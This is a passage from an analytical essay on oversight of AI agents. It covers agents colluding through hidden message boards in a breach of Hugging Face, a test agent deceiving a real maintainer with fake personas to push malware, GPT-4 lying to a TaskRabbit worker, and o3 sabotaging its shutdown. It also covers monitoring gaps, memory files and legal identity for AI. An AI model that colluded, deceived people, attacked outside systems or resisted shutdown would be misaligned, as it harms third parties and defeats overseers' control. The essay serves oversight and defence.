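OpenAI's staff had seen parts of what was happening much earlier. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several failures to notice or act on warnings. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence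 that its own agents might be the attackers.

Reviewing single runs would still have helped a great deal. In later preliminary experiments on a set of the runs, OpenAI's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI uses this reviewer in some products but had not applied it to these tests. The company also believes its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made once it knew what to look for, but they are plausible because the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing. Stopping enough individual runs might have stopped the attack without anyone understanding what the agents were doing as a group.

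Reviewing each run separately works only while some individual action looks dangerous. If the furniture maker limits each run to £500 of wood, two runs can agree to order £400 each from the same supplier, and neither transcript will show a breach. The overseer therefore has to compare runs. For each message between them, the record should show which run wrote it, which runs read it and what those runs did next. The overseer also needs totals across all runs for orders and for contacts with each outside system.

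Some products, such as K2.5's swarm, depend on contact between agents, so contact alone is not a warning sign. But the operator knows which runs it meant to keep apart, and a message between two of those is worth investigating even if its content is harmless. The founder's first message on the board, for example, only asked for ideas. OpenAI now plans to require its staff to escalate unauthorised coordination between runs.

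## Notes left for a successor: memory files and Otto's notebook

On the morning of 9 July 2026, a newcomer to the agents' message board asked the board's founder for its notes. The founder was a run that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. The newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget, and it chose a similar name with a different ending to tell the two apart. According to Wijk and colleagues, the founder reasoned that this "exact duplicate" could "take over research". The founder then posted a dossier of its findings and unfinished projects.

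The newcomer mostly trusted the dossier. It reasoned, in the investigators' paraphrase, that "my predecessor" had already inspected a piece of source code, so it didn't have to. It also inherited the founder's mistaken belief that the scorer would check how agents had reached their answers.

The newcomer had the founder's task and notes, and probably the same model, since nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one model. Its context, budget and transcript were new. The founder was still running hours later, when it repeated another agent's experiment in detail. It had also asked the board whether anyone had login details for Hugging Face. Other agents took up that search, but the newcomer, which had the dossier, doesn't seem to have made it a priority.

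### The store that OpenAI wiped

Three days before the handover, OpenAI had erased an earlier message board. Agents had been leaving notes in an internal software store since May, and on 4 July their activity overloaded it. OpenAI took the store offline the next day and replaced it on 6 July with a fresh copy that had none of the old messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had set up two new boards, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other.

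These agents couldn't have read the old messages on the new system. But OpenAI had trained their model while the old board was in use, so wiping the messages didn't remove what the model had learned. In a timeline, the programmer Simon Willison dates the start of that training to 11 June and notes that the new model could benefit from messages earlier models had left.

The wipe and the repairs that came with it set the agents back. Earlier agents gained administrator access to the store on 26 June, and the new group didn't get it until 13 July. Because OpenAI had also closed the earlier way in, it's unclear how much of the delay came from losing the notes.

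OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes in shared places, often "as a form of external memory" or to test a system. Agents that came across these notes sometimes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the same places to collaborate, though OpenAI describes such improvised collaboration during training as rare. The same note can thus start as one agent's memory and become a message to another. Philosophers have long debated whether writing outside the head can be memory, mainly through the example of a man with a notebook.

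### Otto's notebook

In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the body. The philosopher Gertler divides their argument into a part about processing and a more contentious part about beliefs.

The part about processing uses the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shapes, we would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

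"The Extended Mind" compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think the same is true of Otto before he opens the notebook, because information counts as a belief if it plays the right role in guiding action. They reject the alternative view that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, because it adds a pointless extra step to the explanation of nearly everything he does.

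They list four features that make Otto's case clear:

- constant availability: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant
- ready use: he can get the information without difficulty
- automatic trust: he accepts what he finds there
- past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did

Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether a person must have endorsed information in the past for it to count as a belief, since people may be able to acquire beliefs subliminally or through memory tampering. A guidebook that someone consults once probably wouldn't qualify, and the internet would usually fail several of the criteria. But they allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could play the notebook's role for the other. They conclude that Otto himself is best seen as a system that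 includes his notebook.

### The coupling objection

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They call this mistake the coupling-constitution fallacy. A thing can interact closely with a thinker without being part of the thinker, just as the nerve cells that drive a muscle aren't part of the muscle. Otherwise, they argue, a rock that someone always carried, often used and implicitly trusted would be part of her memory.

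Clark (2006) remarked that the pencil example was meant to refute supporters of the extended mind, "or perhaps merely to terminally embarrass" them. "The Extended Mind" (1998) already partly answers it by claiming that a person and a tool can together form a system that thinks, not that the pencil itself does. It also claims that the system performs worse without the tool, as it would without part of the brain. The rock is a poor comparison with the notebook too, because it holds no information that could guide where anyone walks.

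Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve content whose meaning doesn't come from convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, and the words in a notebook get their meaning the same way, but they think a mental representation of a tree gets its meaning in some other way. Clark's counterexample is a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles that stand for sets. The meaning of the overlap is a convention, yet the picture is part of her thinking. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how she came to have such an image, just as people could picture cars only after someone invented them, but doesn't explain what gives the image its meaning.

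Clark also suggests that a single account of storing and retrieving information might cover both brains and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa answer that he hasn't produced one, and that the evidence shows brains and gadgets process information differently. They concede that psychology has no settled theory of what counts as cognitive. Adams and Aizawa (2010) defended their position again in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition*.

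Their proposal is hard to apply to a language model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model as a function with no memory of its own, so anything new since training has to be in its input. A line from a memory file, a user's request and the model's own earlier reasoning all enter as text, and the same computation handles them. A file that the runtime has just copied into a run's context therefore doesn't differ from the rest of that context in the way Otto's notebook differs from Inga's memory. The objection may still be a reason to keep the file separate from the model's weights.

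*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, "tightly coupled with perception and action". This is a reasonable description of what engineers build, but tight coupling alone doesn't make a memory file part of the agent.

### The dossier, the memory file and the shared repository

| | The founder's dossier | An assistant's memory file | A shared repository |
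|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | No sign that the newcomer kept consulting it | Yes, if the runtime loads it at every start | Only for files that the run opens |
| Ready use | Yes, after decoding | Yes | Harder as the repository grows |
| Automatic trust | Largely | Often, though the agent may not act on it | Mixed |
| Past endorsement by the reader | No | Only for entries the agent wrote or accepted | Mostly no |
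| Causal test: can changing it change what the reader does? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for files the reader opens |
| Counterfactual test: whose policy shaped it? | The founder's | That of whoever wrote each entry | That of whoever wrote each file |
| Control test: who can change it now? | OpenAI, and perhaps no agent | The agent and its user | Anyone with write access |

The memory file has a problem with past endorsement, because the earlier run had accepted the findings but the later run hadn't. One could reply that the two runs were the same agent, but that assumes what the file was supposed to establish. The argument about Otto isn't circular in this way, because nobody doubts that the same man wrote the entry and reads it.

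An assistant's memory file does better on availability, and in one respect better than the notebook, which Otto can't read in the dark. *Bad Memory* (2026) reports that the agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw load plain-text files at the start of each session and can update them. According to *Memorix* (2026), the runtime inserts the full text of such rule files into the context before the agent's loop begins, whereas an ordinary workspace file gets there only if the agent opens it. But an agent can fail to use information it has in memory. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

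Either the agent or someone else may write a memory file. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found that the model writes its own lasting instructions in Cline and Gemini CLI. Several other agents load instructions that only the user writes, and the study doesn't count these as memory. A file of house rules written by a manager could still be constantly available, easy to use and automatically trusted. If the agent doesn't need to have endorsed the contents in the past, the manager's rules become part of its mind, and so does anything an outsider has slipped into the file. *Bad Memory* cites a documented campaign in which malicious add-ons altered files of this kind. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what someone else has inserted into his notebook, but don't answer.

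A memory file may also belong more naturally to the user than to the assistant. *Memory as Asset* (2026) observes that most systems tie memory to a single agent and proposes organising it around people instead. If a customer relied on a file of her preferences that moved with her from one assistant to the next, she, rather than the assistant, would be in Otto's position.

Of the places where the agents left notes, their message board was the least like Otto's notebook. About a day after it began, one agent noted that the list of top-level entries had reached 14 megabytes. Agents also didn't believe everything they read there, which is how people treat a colleague's report but not usually their own memory. When one agent predicted the next wave of resets in the software that ran them, others soon showed the prediction was wrong.

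However, some agents seem to have saved copies of their own notes on the board in case a reset wiped their recent history. An agent that read these notes after a reset was in almost the same position as Otto, since it had written them itself but could no longer remember their contents. The board could therefore serve as a memory for one agent while the other 1,200 or so used it as a noticeboard.

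Clark and Chalmers use a version of the causal test. They imagine a Twin Otto who is physically identical to Otto but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. The furniture maker's overseer could test its agent's note that Northwood delivers late in the same way, by starting 20 runs with the note and 20 without it. If 18 of the runs with the note drop Northwood and 2 of the runs without it do, the note has an effect of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. This shows how much the runs depend on the note, but not that the note is part of the agent. Adams and Aizawa object, in essence, that Clark relies on a causal test to decide what belongs to a mind.

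The counterfactual test assigns the dossier to the founder, which would have written something else if the dossier's effects had been different. Clark and Chalmers's conditions mostly concern the reader, so if they assign the dossier to any agent, it is the newcomer. An overseer can use both answers, looking to the reader to predict what a run will do and to the writer to work out where a mistake came from. The control test may assign the dossier to neither agent. Wijk and colleagues found that agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages on the board but saw none succeed, while OpenAI could erase everything.

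### Whether shared notes make one agent

*Agentic Large Language Models* states that memory enables people to have an identity, and that severe memory loss leads to the loss of it. For AI agents, sharing a memory doesn't seem to be enough to make two runs the same agent. The founder posted its dossier where other agents could read it. If reading it were enough to continue the founder's identity, hundreds of agents could have done so at once, while the founder was still running. Runs that share a memory can also use different models. The agents that regained control of one of OpenAI's systems on 19 July used material left by earlier runs, but ran on a different model from them.

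Runs in an office often follow one another instead of overlapping, which makes the case for treating them as a single agent look stronger. Suppose the furniture maker's assistant runs once a day with the same memory file, and the provider replaces the model in June. The staff will probably keep calling it the same assistant, since the file still lists their suppliers and unfinished jobs. The overseer should be more careful about assuming it is the same, because the new model may respond differently to the same entry.

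Treating each run as a separate agent, and the file as a link between runs, is safer. Clark and Chalmers warn that leaving out the notebook would shrink Otto's self to a mere bundle of current mental states. That is a strange way to think about a person, but it describes a run fairly well, because a run begins with whatever the runtime puts in its context and ends when the loop stops.

### What a monitor should keep

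A monitor may need to treat a store as part of the record even if it isn't part of the agent. To explain why a run dropped Northwood after reading an earlier run's note, the overseer needs the file as it was when the run read it. Another run may have tidied the file since then and removed the note. The runtime should save a copy or a version number of every memory file it loads and every shared file the agent opens.

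Ordinary logs don't necessarily do this. *Inside the Scaffold* points out that some agents save transcripts that later runs never read, so an overseer can keep every transcript and still not have the file that shaped the next run. The record also has to cover reads, not just writes. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote them and the agents that read them.

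When OpenAI took the old message store offline, it preserved the data, so investigators could still read the notes after the agents lost access. Other overseers should do the same, because a store they want to keep from agents may be the best evidence of what the agents did. They should also find out which runs have already read the store. Deleting the dossier after the handover wouldn't have removed its contents from the newcomer's context. Deleting a store also won't undo any training on runs that used it.

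Clark and Chalmers can leave open whether past endorsement is necessary, because they are asking what Otto believes. Anyone assigning accountability has to settle the question, because they must establish who put each entry there. Suppose the note about Northwood is false. An earlier run may have misread the delivery records, the purchasing clerk may have added the note out of a grudge, or a rival supplier may have planted it. The run that dropped Northwood would behave the same way in each case, and the furniture maker would owe Northwood the same. But the furniture maker would need to fix the agent in the first case, speak to the clerk in the second, and perhaps sue the rival in the third.

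Each entry should therefore record its author, the time and the source of the information. A name that the author types in isn't enough, as the impersonation on the message board showed. *Bad Memory* notes that user-maintained memory files are under version control, which keeps a history of changes. But the agent needs its own account, because if it saves changes through the clerk's, the history will list the clerk as the author of the agent's entries.

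## People persuaded to act: the open-source maintainer and the hired worker

An agent can also write under the names of people who don't exist. In July 2026, during a test in Britain, an agent used this tactic to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. The developer refused, but in a test three years earlier, GPT-4 lied to a hired worker, who then did what it asked.

### The maintainer who refused

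The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so no agent escaped from anything, and the figures don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. They do suggest a difference between the models, since Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35.

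XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the worst case the agent first tried permitted methods and failed. It then wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through a program on GitHub, a public site where developers share code. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test. The agent opened an account, proposed a change containing hidden malware and emailed the maintainer, urging them to approve it.

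Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects for his CV, spotted the malware and posted a warning. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a syndicated Reuters report, says the agent insisted that the change was harmless. A second account, in the name of a German engineer called Lena Brandt, then agreed with the agent. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* says he ran the code in a closed-off environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help assess it, and concluded he had been right. The agent called the malware an honest mistake and tried to add it again while appearing to fix the problem. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during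 UK safety tests* says the whole sequence lasted 34.5 hours.

Nobody had told the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI thinks the deception emerged because the agent kept looking for ways to finish a hard task. As in the package incident, it's unclear whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real, since its reasoning suggested at some times that it did and at others that it didn't. In October, Anthropic and AISI each reported that newer models did much less of this. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models had recognised the test.

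### The hired worker of 2023

According to the news site The Record, AISI observed that the deception METR had documented earlier targeted automated graders, not people. But the evaluation team that later became METR had already seen a model deceive a person when the team was still part of the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI's GPT-4 System Card (2023) describes the test. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

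GPT-4 couldn't use a web browser, so a researcher with a TaskRabbit account carried out its instructions on the site. The researchers had also suggested using TaskRabbit, but GPT-4 came up with the lie itself. The test is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4 would lie to a person when somebody else set up the conversation, but poor evidence that it could have found and hired a worker alone. The 2026 agent chose its own target, opened its own accounts and answered objections without a researcher relaying its messages.

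### How well models persuade

One refusal and one success are weak evidence of how often persuasion works. The best measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The best-performing experts could win up to £1,000.

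| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

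The AI's advantage on policy seems to have come from writing longer messages faster. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An overseer could limit an agent's messages in a similar way, but the agent would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and nobody tested how the limit affects donations.

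The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes matters. In a follow-up survey, mostly ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. This decline matters less when an agent needs someone to approve a change or send a payment, because the person only has to be persuaded once.

### Deceived, paid and convinced

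Suppose the furniture maker's agent is trying to get a timber supplier paid £2,000 in advance. It could falsely tell the purchasing clerk that the manager has approved the payment. It could hire a freelance bookkeeper to make the payment. Or it could truthfully tell the clerk that the supplier gives a 10% discount for paying early.

The causal test doesn't distinguish these cases if each message raises the chance of payment by the same amount. A message's measured persuasiveness is also a poor guide to whether it is true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind. They also found almost no correlation (0.05) between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the persuader had lied.

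Under the control test, the agent has the most control over the bookkeeper, because it can change the amount or cancel the job until the money goes out. It can steer the deceived clerk for as long as she believes the lie. It may have the least control over the clerk who knows about the discount, because she may pay even if the agent's goal changes, since the discount is still available.

The counterfactual test is the most informative here, but we have to decide what the person knows when we apply it. The convinced clerk would stop if the supplier withdrew the discount, so she is a separate agent. The deceived clerk would also refuse if she knew the truth, and the definition by Kenton and colleagues assumes that agents can learn about such changes. But the lie is meant to keep her from learning about them. As long as she believes it, she'll pay whether or not the manager has approved, and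 only the AI agent's policy depends on whether the approval is real.

An overseer can therefore ask what the person would do if she knew the facts, and what she would do knowing only what the agent has let her find out. If she would refuse in the first case and pay in the second, she is a separate agent whose judgement the AI has bypassed on this one point. This can be fragile, as in Demir's case, because he could run the code himself. For a paid person, the result depends on what the job description leaves out. The TaskRabbit worker knew the task but did not know that a program was asking, which is what a CAPTCHA is meant to detect.

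### Innocent agency and the intervening act

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, criminal law has long treated a person who deceives someone else into carrying out a crime as the one who committed it. The "innocent agent" is the deceived person, not software. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison and told her it was medicine for the baby. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's own five-year-old found it and gave it to the baby, who died. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, although neither the nurse nor the child knew it was poison. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves.

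If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, this doctrine would have shifted responsibility from the maintainer to whoever was behind the deception. That was an AI agent, which a court can't currently convict, and AISI hadn't intended any attack on a real project. The doctrine would therefore have cleared the maintainer without identifying anyone else to convict, much as *Morris* leaves a gap when a model publishes the code. The case would be simpler if a person had told the agent to trick maintainers, because that person would have intended what both the agent and the deceived maintainers did.

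When the second person isn't deceived, the law usually treats the act as theirs. Hart and Honoré explain in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act, which lawyers call an intervening act, normally breaks the chain of causation between the first person and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the first man's manslaughter conviction because the other man had chosen freely and knew what he was doing.

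By this standard, the clerk who pays early to get a real discount breaks the causal chain, but the clerk who believes a lie about the manager doesn't, because her act isn't informed. A bookkeeper who knows what the payment is for also acts voluntarily, since a fee doesn't make an act unfree. The law can still treat whoever hires a willing criminal as an accomplice and punish them for encouraging or arranging the crime. Hart and Honoré accordingly distinguish giving somebody a reason to act from ordinary causation, though they hold that it can also make a person responsible.

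A voluntary act is also a weaker defence for anyone who had a duty to prevent it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht while the officers in charge of them slept. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the owners, even though the boys had acted on purpose. An injured person could make a similar argument against a company that let its agent write to strangers without checking the messages.

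### Watching the messages without counting the person

Treating people as extensions of a machine can seem insulting because it appears to deny that they act for themselves. The GitHub incident supports that objection, since Demir and the maintainer weighed the evidence and stopped the attack. If they had been parts of the agent, their refusal would have been a malfunction. An overseer may also record, repair or switch off the parts of an agent, but has no right to do any of that to a student in Texas.

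The objection can go too far, though. Under the legal doctrine of innocent agency, a deceived person is treated as the deceiver's instrument for a single act, mainly to avoid blaming the deceived person for it. This doesn't deny that the person can think.

An overseer can read the agent's messages, and hold them back if necessary, without counting the recipients as parts of the agent. This answers the objection well, but reading the messages one by one may not be enough. On GitHub, one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for its independent review. The thank-you message looks harmless unless the reader knows that one agent controlled both accounts. The record should therefore list every account an agent opens or uses, and link each message to what the agent knew when it wrote it. Somebody also has to check the messages' factual claims,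 because recipients evidently do this poorly.

The agent's reasoning may not always be available for comparison. Overseers of Mythos 5 see its reasoning as summarized by a smaller model. AISI reported that the smaller model seemed at one point to refuse to continue, stating that it wouldn't assist with social engineering, so the summary was missing where an overseer most needed it. A refusal like that should itself trigger an alert.

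Messages also need checking before they go out. AISI's security team noticed the attack through general network monitoring and only later reviewed the transcripts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour and is building real-time monitoring. According to XenoSpectrum, the October analyses found that attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but that it almost never stopped an attack once it had begun one. The first message to an outsider is therefore the best one to hold for review.

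Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling recipients that an AI wrote a message didn't make it less persuasive. Such labels are still worth using because people should know whether they are dealing with an AI before they decide what to do. The TaskRabbit worker, for example, asked directly whether the customer was a robot and was entitled to a true answer.

### Small chances and many people

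An agent doesn't have to be very persuasive if it can write to enough people. Suppose it asks 300 people for the same favour, each has a 1% chance of agreeing, and none of them would do it without being asked. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

and on average three will. The agent's capacity to control any one of these people is only about 0.005 bits, far below even the clerk's 0.07. But its capacity to control whether anybody does the favour is about 0.86 bits, which is close to what it would have with a script. Testing each person separately would suggest that the agent controls almost nothing, although it can be fairly sure of getting what it wants.

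An overseer who approves each message because it will probably fail would approve all 300. To keep the overall chance of success below 5%, the agent would have to stop after five people. Like the furniture maker's spending limit, this cap has to apply across all runs and accounts, because three runs that each write to five people have a combined 14% chance of success.

It is also harder to say whose act it was. In the donation experiment, the share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That effect on the group is well established, but it may be impossible to prove that any particular donor gave because of the AI, since that person might have given anyway. Even if one could identify the three people in 300 who agreed, and each had acted freely and knew the facts, whoever sent the messages could have predicted that about three would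 agree. It would be odd if their voluntary acts excused a sender who had counted on them. Accountability therefore has to cover the decision to send all the messages as well as each person's response.

The calculation assumes that people don't talk to one another. Demir posted his warning where the maintainer and everybody else could read it, and such a warning can lower the chance of persuading all the remaining recipients at once. But an agent that writes to 300 people privately avoids this, since each sees only one message and has no reason to think there are others. Access is another limit. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, and that platforms' identity checks may keep AI from reaching the people it is meant to persuade. The agent in AISI's test had to get around GitHub's sign-up checks before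 it could argue with anyone.

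## Legal identity for AI agents: the algorithmic corporation

People who read the argument with Demir on GitHub couldn't tell how many agents were behind the accounts or who was running them. To answer both questions, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp.

### One assistant, seventeen copies

Their opening example is set in 2030. A user lets her assistant, a future version of Claude, improve her home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself. Some consult a network analysis service that runs on an OpenAI model, while a group of small open-source Qwen models surveys the surroundings. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the house, coordinates with the rest and reports twenty minutes later that the connection could be 60% better.

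Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using other people's networks without authorisation, including a defence contractor's. The user asks Claude to investigate, and Claude reports that the Qwen models had consulted an outside mapping service. An AI that identified itself as a particular build of Claude had approved one of the proposed routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the Qwen models no longer exist.

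If each run counts as an agent, there are eighteen Claude agents, plus the other companies' models. If runs with the same weights count as one agent, there may be a single Claude, but it could include the unidentified run, which may have been working for somebody else. Counting by goal might group the assistant with its copies and the Qwen models and leave out the mapping service, but only if someone could establish what each was trying to do.

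### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity links each of an AI's actions to a human principal, much as banks must verify who their customers are. It requires telling AIs apart only well enough that nobody is held responsible for another person's agent. Even this is difficult, because users and developers have a reason to keep their agents' actions hard to trace, and starting another copy of a model is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

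Thick identity means identifying the agents themselves as lasting units with stable, coherent goals. A court could then fine an agent, or a regulator could withdraw its licence.

Arbel and colleagues compare AI agents with employees to explain why thin identity isn't enough. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law may hold Walmart liable for ordering the killing or for failing to prevent it when it easily could have. But the law also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could easily have dropped it. An AI's owner likewise often can't predict what the agent will decide, and checking every decision would cancel the benefit of having an agent. Penalties that hinder the agent's own goals might work in such cases. The agent would only have to pursue goals and change course when its actions set those goals back, and wouldn't need to be conscious or afraid.

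Penalties work only if they fall on the right unit. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to things Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Kenton and colleagues' method gives the same answers, since it assigns decisions that serve a shared utility to a single agent.

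Nobody can read an AI system's goals directly. Two runs may behave alike for different reasons, and an agent's model, instructions and memory can be replaced bit by bit. It's also unclear whether a model treats its copies as itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 initial experiments. It resisted less when the prompt asked it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the prompt said the computer hosted their only copy. This suggests that some models' behavior depends on whether other copies would survive. The evidence is weak because the models date from 2025 and may have responded only to the wording.

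### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp is a legal person that humans own and AIs run. Setting one up and using it would involve these steps:

1. A human registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. The registry gives it a unique number.
2. The A-corp holds property of its own, including the computing time its AIs run on. It can make contracts, sue and be sued.
3. The owner gives an AI manager a private cryptographic key. With it, the manager attaches a digital certificate to each action it takes for the A-corp. An action without the certificate doesn't legally count as the A-corp's.
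4. The manager can issue tokens that let other AIs act for the A-corp within limits of time, amount or type of action. It can also revoke them.
5. Anyone dealing with the A-corp checks the certificate against the public registry, which should take a fraction of a second.

Suppose the furniture maker registers an A-corp and puts £10,000 into it. The managing run gives one sub-agent a token to read suppliers' prices and another a token to order up to £500 of wood before Friday. If the second tries to order £600 worth, the supplier's system rejects the order. The helper model at the other firm gets a token that only lets it read the contracts. Each signature leads back through a token to the manager and the owner, so neither the supplier nor a court has to decide whether Friday's ordering run is the same agent as Monday's.

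Anything an AI does with valid credentials would be the A-corp's own act. The A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent acted outside its job, as a company sometimes can about an employee. The owners would normally risk only their stake. Courts could hold them personally liable if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it to hide a fraud, and limited liability would not protect owners who directly ordered the wrongdoing.

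Arbel and colleagues expect some businesses to insist on certificates even if no law requires them, but they think too few will. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle cannot ask for one beforehand, and a money launderer would prefer to deal with an AI that has none. They therefore want the law to eventually require A-corps for AIs that take significant actions in public, and to require businesses that deal with those AIs to check their credentials.

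### Incentives and selection

A registry with named owners would provide much of what thin identity requires. Arbel and colleagues make a bolder claim about thick identity. They think A-corps would become coherent agents without anyone having to find out the goals of the AIs inside them.

They argue that an AI managing an A-corp has a reason to protect the A-corp's assets, because it needs computing time, and usually money, whatever its goal. In their view, the greatest danger to those assets is another AI with a powerful token and different aims. Suppose one copy of Claude holds the key and has to book a flight to Istanbul, while another copy has to book one to Copenhagen. The first might let the second compare taxi prices and give it more authority only after it has proved reliable. The second might accept, since it can't buy anything without an A-corp. Authority would therefore tend to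 go to AIs that share the manager's goals, and other AIs would do limited work in return for some use of the resources.

Managers will sometimes choose badly, but selection is supposed to remove the A-corps where this happens. An A-corp whose AIs fight over its money will soon run out and be unable to pay for the computing time they need. Most of the A-corps that remain will have parts that work towards the same ends. Fines would matter to them because a fine leaves less money for those ends.

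Nobody has tried an algorithmic corporation. The registry doesn't exist, and the argument about incentives and selection rests on an analogy with ordinary firms, not on results from AI agents. The simplest parts have the best support. Keys and limited tokens already protect email accounts and bank transfers, and Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that people govern partly through software. Arbel and colleagues have also put a simulation online that lets readers change the legal penalties and see how language models respond. It may show that a model takes a fine into account when somebody describes one, but it doesn't show that many AIs with separate tasks will organise themselves around a shared bank balance.

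The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence on both sides. Many agents put the group ahead of their own scores, so an agent can apparently act for a unit larger than its own run. But the recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose, and such an agent has no reason to avoid a fine. Most of today's runs also end within hours, so whether the A-corp is solvent next year is irrelevant to an agent's goals unless they extend beyond its current task.

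Even a perfectly coherent A-corp might not be careful. Suppose the furniture maker's A-corp, with its £10,000, can take a shortcut that earns £3,000 and has a 5% chance of causing £500,000 of damage. The expected damage is £25,000, so the shortcut is a bad idea for everyone taken together. But the A-corp can't lose more than it has, so it faces an expected loss of about

0.05 × £10,000 = £500

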